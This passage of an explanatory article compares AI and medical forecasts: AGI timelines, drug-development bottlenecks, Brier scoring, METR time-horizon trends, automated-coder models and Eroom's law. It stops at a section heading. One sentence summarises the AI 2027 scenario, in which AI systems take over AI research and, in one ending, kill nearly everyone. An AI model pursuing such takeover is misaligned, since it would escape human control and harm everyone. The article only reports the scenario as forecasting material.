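# Forecasting medical and AI progress: why optimists and sceptics disagree about timelines

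## What optimists and sceptics predict about medicine and AI

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) and medicine will reach particular milestones, and how likely they are to do so by a given date, currently differ widely. People increasingly forecast the two fields together, because the heads of several AI companies expect their systems to take over much of the work of biologists. Some of these executives talk of curing most major diseases by the mid-2030s. Over the same period, many drug developers expect AI to shorten the development of a drug by a few years.

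In this dispute, *optimists* expect fast progress and *sceptics* expect slower progress. An optimist in this sense may still dread the result. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. The milestone that AI forecasters argue about most is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though almost everyone who gives a date for it defines it slightly differently.

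AI has lately progressed much faster than medicine. AI systems now settle long-open problems in mathematics, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared any AI-designed drug by November 2026, according to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. Optimists expect medicine to catch up, while sceptics take the gap as a sign that a lack of intelligence was never the main obstacle to medical progress.

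### The optimists' forecasts

Much of the argument goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years.

Those 5 to 10 years start when what he calls powerful AI arrives, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work on a computer as a remote employee would, on tasks lasting hours or weeks, and it can direct laboratory equipment and people. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he deliberately left the question of its date out of the essay. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the century of biology would be complete between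 2031 and 2036. If it arrived in 2035, the window would move to 2040 to 2045, which would still fit the essay's forecast.

The factor of ten comes from a guess about how biology advances. Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress, and that powerful AI could find such tools at least ten times as fast. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. His list of what would follow includes treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He expected the list to be wrong in its details.

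He has restated the forecast many times since, and the wording matters:

- In January 2025 he guessed that AI would be better than all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025) also has him repeating the century of biology in five or ten years, if people "really get this A.I. stuff right".
- In July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet delivering ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.
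- In September 2026 he posted that curing most human disease in five to ten years may be possible, as Rawat reports.
- On 10 November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* quotes the remark.
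- Nine days later, as trading began, he said that a sufficiently powerful AI working with people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. That version comes from newmoney's *Novartis*, a Greek article mainly about a drug company chief who doubts that AI will cure cancer within ten years.

The timelines in the September post and the investor video start on the day Amodei spoke, while the essay's starts when powerful AI arrives, so the later predictions are much bolder. If the essay's 5 to 10 years still hold, then for the diseases to be gone by late 2036, powerful AI would have to arrive by about 2031 at the fast end of his range, or exist already at the slow end. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put powerful AI one to two years away or "considerably further out". In the video he did make the wider promise of an "age of miracles" conditional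 on "if we do this right", meaning managing the risks and earning the public's trust, which is a different condition from the essay's.

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI lab now called Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. In May 2026 he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and had begun to see 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

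That estimate is already out of date. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* recounts, but in October 2026 he said two to three. In ten months his range moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029. Since August 2026 he has been chairman rather than chief executive of Google DeepMind, and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He still runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*.

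He attributed his change of view to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and to growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. As late as January 2026, he told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* that he leaned towards thinking one or two more big breakthroughs were necessary. He also told Axios that he had picked some slightly provocative terms to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. That probably applies more to phrases like "foothills of the singularity" than to the dates, but an outsider can't fully separate the two.

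Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when he launched a new model in September 2026, while calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman thus had AGI arriving about now and Hassabis had it two or three years away, but they may not disagree at all about what current systems can do.

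### The sceptics' forecasts

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drugmaker Vertex, calls the idea that AI will cure 90% of human disease in seven years "complete BS". Vertex tried some 50 AI firms without getting a working drug. According to NDTV's summary, Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about digital medicine, thinks current AI models lack the causal and biological understanding to produce cures reliably. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, shares that view and said Amodei's video made promises "that would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush" (Holmes went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt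 even good tools.

Several news reports contrast Leiden's phrase with Amodei's video. The phrase first appeared a week before the video, in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted. Leiden was recalling a conversation with a tech leader he did not name.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, is more sceptical. He told the Financial Times that researchers understand only about 5% of how the human body works, so AI models have much less to learn from than they do in programming or language. Realtid's *Novartis vd*, a Swedish account of the interview, reports that Novartis thinks AI might cut the average time to develop a drug from twelve years to eight within a decade. It might also raise the share of candidates that succeed after entering human trials from 8% to 12%. Both are improvements by a factor of 1.5, whereas Amodei predicts a factor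 of ten. According to newmoney, Narasimhan guessed that the outcome would fall between the AI companies' ambitions and his own industry's caution.

The two sides disagree less on some of this than they seem to. Topol and Marcus are describing current models, and Amodei said much the same about current models in July. Leiden's evidence also comes from existing AI tools. These points bear on the essay's forecast only if the gap between today's systems and powerful AI is wide, or if biology would stay slow even after powerful AI arrived. Narasimhan's 5% is an argument that biology would stay slow, so it challenges the forecast more directly.

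Drugmakers are also divided. In April 2024 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said that with AI's help scientists would probably "understand most diseases" within three to five years, or by 2027 to 2029, according to Semafor's *Moderna CEO says AI will help scientists understand ‘most diseases’*. His forecast was about understanding diseases, and cures would come later.

### Expecting speed and welcoming it

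In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and progress speeds up sharply. In one of its two endings the AIs kill nearly everyone. The scenario is an *accelerationist forecast*, meaning it predicts that the pace of progress will rise, though the group would much prefer that it didn't. Amodei looks forward to the cures but also describes the arrival of this technology as a turbulent rite of passage that will test humanity as a species.

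Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, takes the opposite view from the *AI 2027* group. He responded to the video by saying, "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely" (Kalinic, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*).

Both sides also have money at stake. AI leaders raise capital by promising fast progress. Amodei made his "relics" remark to investors in a share offering priced to raise roughly $60 billion, and Isomorphic had just raised $5 billion. Drugmakers are defending the value of their expertise, and The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* found executives worrying that their AI suppliers would become rivals. Narasimhan has interests on both sides, so his doubts about Anthropic's forecast favour one of his interests and work against the other.

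### Four dates that the dispute often merges

"AI will cure this disease by 2035" could refer to any of four dates:

1. A capability exists: a machine or a laboratory technique can do the thing that a cure requires.
2. Somebody discovers a treatment.
3. Trials show that the treatment works, and a regulator approves it.
4. Most of the patients who need it get it.

Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, shows how far apart these dates can be. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. In July 2019 doctors in the United States treated their first sickle cell patient with CRISPR-edited cells, and her attacks of pain largely stopped. British and American regulators approved the treatment, Casgevy, in late 2023. Leiden's company, Vertex, sells it for about $2.2 million per patient in the United States, and patients first need chemotherapy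 to clear their bone marrow. Most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where very few patients can get the treatment.

An optimist and a sceptic can both be right about the same disease. In 2012, an optimist could have correctly predicted that gene editing would free somebody from sickle cell disease before 2020, and a sceptic could have correctly predicted that nearly everyone with the disease would still have it in 2025.

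The current forecasts can be sorted the same way. Hassabis and Brockman predict when a capability will arrive. In his essay, Amodei writes mostly about discovery and assumes that trials can be quick. "Relics of the past", taken literally, is a claim about the fourth date, since a disease isn't a relic while most patients are still waiting for the drug. Ricks and Narasimhan talk mainly about trials and approval, and Narayanan and Kapoor about use.

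### How a drug gets from idea to patient

Drug development usually begins with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. If it looks safe enough, the company asks a regulator for permission to try it in people, and three phases of human trials follow. The trade association BIO and two data firms tracked how drug candidates fared in those trials between 2011 and 2020. The trial and review rows below use their figures, and the first row uses the Novartis average.

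| Stage | What the researchers want to know | Usual time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Does the molecule act on the target without obvious harm? | about 4 years | |
| Phase I | Is it safe in a few dozen people, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Are there signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it beat a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands? | 3.3 years | 58% |
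| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four percentages gives just under 8%, which people often round to one in ten. The success rate is lowest in Phase II, where researchers usually get their first real evidence of whether the idea behind the drug was right. Safety remains a problem after Phase I. According to a McKinsey partner whom Rawat cites, about a quarter of mid-stage and late-stage failures come from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, and current AI models struggle to predict those effects.

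The times in the table add up to more than fourteen years. Novartis puts its average at twelve years, and NDTV gives ten to twelve for the industry. The figures probably differ because people average over different drugs and start counting at different points.

How long a trial takes depends heavily on its *endpoint*, the outcome researchers measure. If the endpoint is survival, they have to wait for deaths. Regulators sometimes accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier marker such as a shrinking tumour, in place of the outcome patients care about. Large effects also show up sooner and in fewer people. Amodei therefore thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well, and he points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which won approval in nine months. But the vaccine trials had a large advantage because thousands of people were catching the disease every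 day. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds may wait many years for enough of the untreated group to fall ill, unless regulators accept a marker in the blood or brain instead.

After a drug is approved, the company still has to manufacture enough of it, insurers and health services have to agree to pay for it, and doctors have to start prescribing it before it reaches patients.

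### How to write and score a forecast

For anyone to be able to score a forecast, it needs an event clear enough to check, a date, and a probability. "Relics of the past in less than a decade" gives only a date. The essay's 95% cut in cancer deaths comes closer. A forecaster could turn that into "the US cancer death rate in 2036, adjusted for age, will be at least 95% below the 2024 rate" and assign it a probability. If a forecast has a condition, such as powerful AI arriving by 2027, the scorer normally discards it when the condition fails.

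The most complete forecast of when something will happen gives probabilities for a range of dates. People often report only the *median forecast*, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, the median is the middle member's answer. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) reported that Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, so 2028 was his median. A median doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks other dates are. Two people can share Legg's median while one is nearly sure of AGI by 2032 and the other sees a one-in-four chance that it takes until 2050.

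A forecaster can sensibly start with the *base rate*, which is how often the event happened in comparable past cases. About 8% of drugs entering Phase I are eventually approved. The hard part is choosing the *reference class*, the set of cases to count as comparable. In the BIO data, about 5% of cancer drugs got from Phase I to approval, against roughly 24% of drugs for blood disorders. Forecasters have no agreed reference class for the arrival of large numbers of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners.

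Once events have happened, scorers can check a forecaster's *calibration* and *Brier score*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they called 10% likely happened about one time in ten. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across all of a forecaster's predictions, where *p* is the probability they gave, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

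Say ten drugs enter Phase I and one of them eventually wins approval. Four forecasters had each given a probability for every drug:

- Ana said 10% for all ten. Her nine small errors cost 0.01 each and her one large error costs 0.81, for an average of 0.09.
- Ben said 50% for all ten and scores 0.25.
- Cleo said 0% for all ten and scores 0.10.
- Dev said 60% for the drug that made it and 5% for each of the others, and scores about 0.02.

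Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she has no idea which drug will succeed, and she barely beats Cleo, who said no to everything. When success is rare, almost any pessimist gets a good-looking score, so it makes sense to compare forecasters' scores with the score from always predicting the base rate on the same questions. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score here and makes 2 the worst possible score.

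A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so Legg's estimate will score the same at the end of 2028 whether or not AGI has arrived. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one requires many questions, or one question asked for many different dates.

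## Extrapolating trends: AI abilities that double and drug research that slows

The simplest way to forecast when a milestone will be reached is to draw a line through past measurements and extend it until it crosses the milestone. Optimists about AI usually do this with the length of the tasks that AI models can finish, which has lately doubled every few months. Sceptics about medicine use the number of new drugs per research dollar, which halved about every nine years for six decades.

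If a quantity is now *a* and keeps doubling every *d* months, it will reach a milestone *b* in *d* × log₂(*b*/*a*) months, because log₂(*b*/*a*) is the number of doublings between the two. The hard part is deciding what to measure, estimating how fast it is growing, and choosing which value to use as the milestone.

### How METR measures time horizons

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, proposed rating each model by its *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

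METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff collect self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as possible, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which can be written as

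*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, but the 80% horizon is more relevant to anyone who needs work done reliably.

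A model's chance of success also varies between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original data, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found that the later the starting year, the shorter the doubling time. It was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

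*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that models' 50% horizons double about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the fitted trend, though METR changed the tasks in between.

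One possible milestone is a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach it in autumn 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in mid-2030 at the older seven-month pace. They would reach a working month of 167 hours in September 2027 or June 2028, respectively. The graph can't show which of these lengths, if any, would let a company do without its engineers.

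### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a model to answer that question. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the version in use in August.

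The model tracks *effective compute*, which is roughly the amount of computing used to train the leading AI system, adjusted upwards as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Then they simulate the growth of effective compute, including the help that AI gives to AI research, and note when it reaches that level. They run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a probability for each date.

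They have three ways, or *anchors*, for estimating the level needed:

- **Time horizon.** The forecaster guesses what METR horizon an automated coder would have and works out how much effective compute that implies. People disagree about the right horizon, and about whether growth will be *superexponential*, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last. That could happen if an AI able to handle a one-year project needed little extra skill for a two-year one.
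- **Coding uplift.** Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so 2x means twice as fast. The forecaster estimates the present uplift and how quickly it is growing.
- **Revenue.** The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster extends that relationship to the revenue a company might earn once it had an automated coder.

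Each forecaster weights the three anchors and then adjusts the result by judgement. All of them give uplift the most weight because, although time horizons are easier to measure, it is clearer what level of uplift would count as arrival.

The forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Somebody who expects politicians to slow AI down could therefore accept every number in the model and still expect a later date. Earlier versions were unclear about this assumption.

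For the uplift anchor, Lifland and colleagues offer a simpler formula that gives similar results. An uplift of 1x means AI is no help at all, so they track the gain, uplift minus one, and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used 2x for the current uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the target. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

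Other inputs give very different dates, still with a 20x target:

| Present uplift | Five-month doubling | 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 months (April 2030) | 31 months (March 2029) |
| 1.7x | 24 months (August 2028) | 17 months (January 2028) |
| 2x | 21 months (May 2028) | 15 months (November 2027) |
| 4x | 13 months (September 2027) | 9 months (May 2027) |

The 1.04x input is the low end of what METR measured in a study of programmers. METR thinks the true figure was higher because people who relied most on AI were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. The 4x input is the average from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, and staff at an AI company may well overrate their tools.

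The estimated doubling time rests on similar evidence. The multiplier in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress felt slower.

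The target matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds only three and a half months. The present uplift matters most when it is small. Doubling a small gain moves the date by a full doubling time, so at Kokotajlo's pace the difference between 1.04x and 1.08x moves it by five months. That difference would be hard to detect in a study of programmers. People can agree on the equation and on how AI progress works and still arrive at dates three years apart.

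The time-horizon anchor behaves in the same way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models were part of the reason, but Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. On a plain extrapolation at four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

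In August Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and this gave him some confidence in it. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because one person chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters concede that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. The anchors also all depend on the success of the same few companies' coding agents, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

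The August forecast was out of date in less than three months. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the set, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

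The group now forecasts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, and is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The group's methods still give different dates. Keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7x estimate gives a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in employees' own reports of uplift gives mid-2028. If 1.7x is right, the August model's range of outcomes was too narrow, but the model needs much less correction if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

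Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this confidential information could speed up other developers. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think extra spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

### Eroom's law

The best-known trend line in medicine points down. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a financial analyst covering the drug industry, and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. (Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker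 Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling.)

Sixty years at that rate is 6.7 halvings, or a fall of about a hundredfold. Scannell gives the same figure for the period up to 2010 in a later essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Meanwhile, the tools became far cheaper. According to Molecule, a platform for funding biomedical research, the cost of DNA sequencing fell ten-billion-fold and that of X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of proteins, fell ten-thousand-fold.

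Using Eroom's law to forecast a date also requires an assumption about spending. Suppose, for illustration, that turning the major diseases into minor ones would take 500 new drugs, and that companies now produce 50 a year. If spending and output per dollar both stay level, this would take ten years. If spending stays level but output per dollar keeps halving every nine years, it would take 19 years, and companies would never produce more than about 650 further drugs. To hold output at 50 a year, they would have to raise spending by 8% a year on top of inflation.

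Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes.

- The *"better than the Beatles"* problem. A new pop song would struggle if everybody could already get the Beatles' whole catalogue for free and never tired of it. Old drugs are like that catalogue. Once patents run out they are cheap, doctors trust them, and a new drug has to improve on them.
- The *"cautious regulator"* problem. After each safety scandal regulators ask for more evidence, and they rarely relax the rules again.
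- The *"throw money at it"* tendency. When returns on research looked good, companies added people and projects in the hope of reaching the market first, and raised the cost of each success.
- The *"basic research–brute force"* bias. Companies overrated how far molecular biology and mass screening of chemicals would raise the odds that a drug works in patients.

Better AI could plausibly help researchers choose what to test. It would help much less with the "better than the Beatles" problem, which is that new drugs must improve on effective existing ones. Even a very well-designed cholesterol drug would still have to beat cheap generic statins in trials large enough to detect a small extra benefit.

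The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two others, reported that output per dollar had begun to rise. It attributed much of the rise to better information, such as genetic evidence that a target matters in people, which helps companies drop weak candidates earlier. The FDA's drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024.

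The rise in yearly drug approvals is real, but smaller than it looks. Research spending also rose a lot, so drugs per dollar improved much less than drugs per year. About half of the 2024 approvals were for rare diseases, where companies can run smaller trials and charge very high prices. Counting approvals treats a drug for a few hundred patients as equal to one for millions.

So a sceptic who extended the trend line in 2010 would have been wrong almost at once. Sceptics can make the weaker claim, which has held up better, that enormous improvements in laboratory tools over 70 years have never produced a comparable improvement in drug output.

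### How long such trends last

Some exponential trends last for decades. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and Eroom's law held for about 60. The earlier data did not show when either trend would end.

In METR's data on AI abilities up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered an S-curve, which levels off, but rejected it because no slowdown had appeared. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasting when growth will slow therefore requires arguing from its causes, such as money, chips and training methods.

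In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, attributed the recent tenfold yearly growth largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of spending on computing. As of November 2026 the slowdown hadn't appeared, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

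In January, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Extrapolating the older trend gave a little under 20 hours. About a month later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But METR's November measurement of 27 hours was close to her January median, although METR used harder tasks.

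Part of the trouble is that METR had been running out of tasks that models fail. A benchmark *saturates* when models succeed at nearly everything in it. With so few failures, the fitted curve gives only a very uncertain estimate of the limit of a model's ability. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

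The harder tasks in the November report help with this, but long tasks are expensive to time. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its own peers. If those people were slow, every horizon is too long. A constant error of that kind would shift the line up without changing its slope, so it would affect the date when AI is forecast to reach a given skill more than the forecast pace of progress.

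### Whether the benchmark tracks useful work

Scores on a benchmark can also keep rising after it stops measuring what people care about. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Witkin similarly complains that METR's tasks are marked by a computer, involve no colleagues, and are ones where mistakes have few consequences. METR lists these limitations itself, and says its tasks are closer to work for a new hire or a freelancer than for someone who knows the project.

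METR's November report included some work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, but on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, which would explain why coding improved first. A choice of research direction is much harder to check, and it may take months to find out whether it was right.

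The sharpest challenge uses data from inside the AI companies. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at the November pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

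OpenAI's own figures look better at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

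The agents' success rates varied a lot by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A sceptic can fairly point to the 16 minutes and an optimist to the doubling. Which one matters depends on whether a company gains much from an assistant that fails half the time, and that depends on how easily people can catch the failures.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from 100-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks. The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore about human task time, and the same models might show steady or slowing progress on another measure. This matters less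 for a forecast tied to a practical milestone, such as a company preferring AI to its engineers, because the measure only has to predict when that happens.

### Whether laboratory tools are a fair comparison for AI

The sceptics' inference also depends on which earlier tools they compare AI with. Over the decades Eroom's law covers, researchers got cheaper sequencing, faster chemistry and automated screening, but the number of drugs developed per dollar fell. If AI is comparable to those tools, the base rate for a tool transforming drug development is close to zero.

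Amodei rejects that classification. He asks readers to picture AI as a virtual biologist who does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing new methods, and he expects the gains to come from that work. On that view, using AI is more like hiring far more and far better scientists than like buying a sequencing machine, which only makes one step cheaper. But the industry did hire many more scientists during the decline, and "throw money at it" is one of Scannell's explanations for it, so the optimists' argument has to rest on the scientists being better.

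In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a search through many candidates using imperfect tests, such as experiments in mice. The most important factor in their model was how well a test's results correlate with results in patients. Raising that correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.5 to 0.6, could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. Cheaper tools mostly let companies test more candidates. If their tests were also getting slightly worse at predicting what happens in people, the decline is much easier to explain.

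The past record of drug research gives strong reason to doubt AI that only designs molecules faster. It provides little evidence about AI that could predict which drugs will work in people, because no such tool existed during most of those years. The closest equivalent is genetic evidence, whose use spread at about the time the decline stopped. Any difference between the two kinds of AI should appear in Phase II trials, where drug candidates fail most often. Better predictions about patients should lower that failure rate, while faster chemistry would leave it roughly unchanged.

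## How bottlenecks limit the gains from cheaper thinking

If AI learned to predict which drugs will work in people, researchers would have much better ideas at almost no cost, but they would still have to grow cells, recruit patients and wait for results. The slowest necessary step in a process is its *bottleneck*, and it limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Optimists and sceptics both accept this, but they disagree about how much of medicine's slowness comes from steps that better thinking can't shorten, and about whether AI research has the same problem.

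### How Amodei reaches a tenfold speed-up

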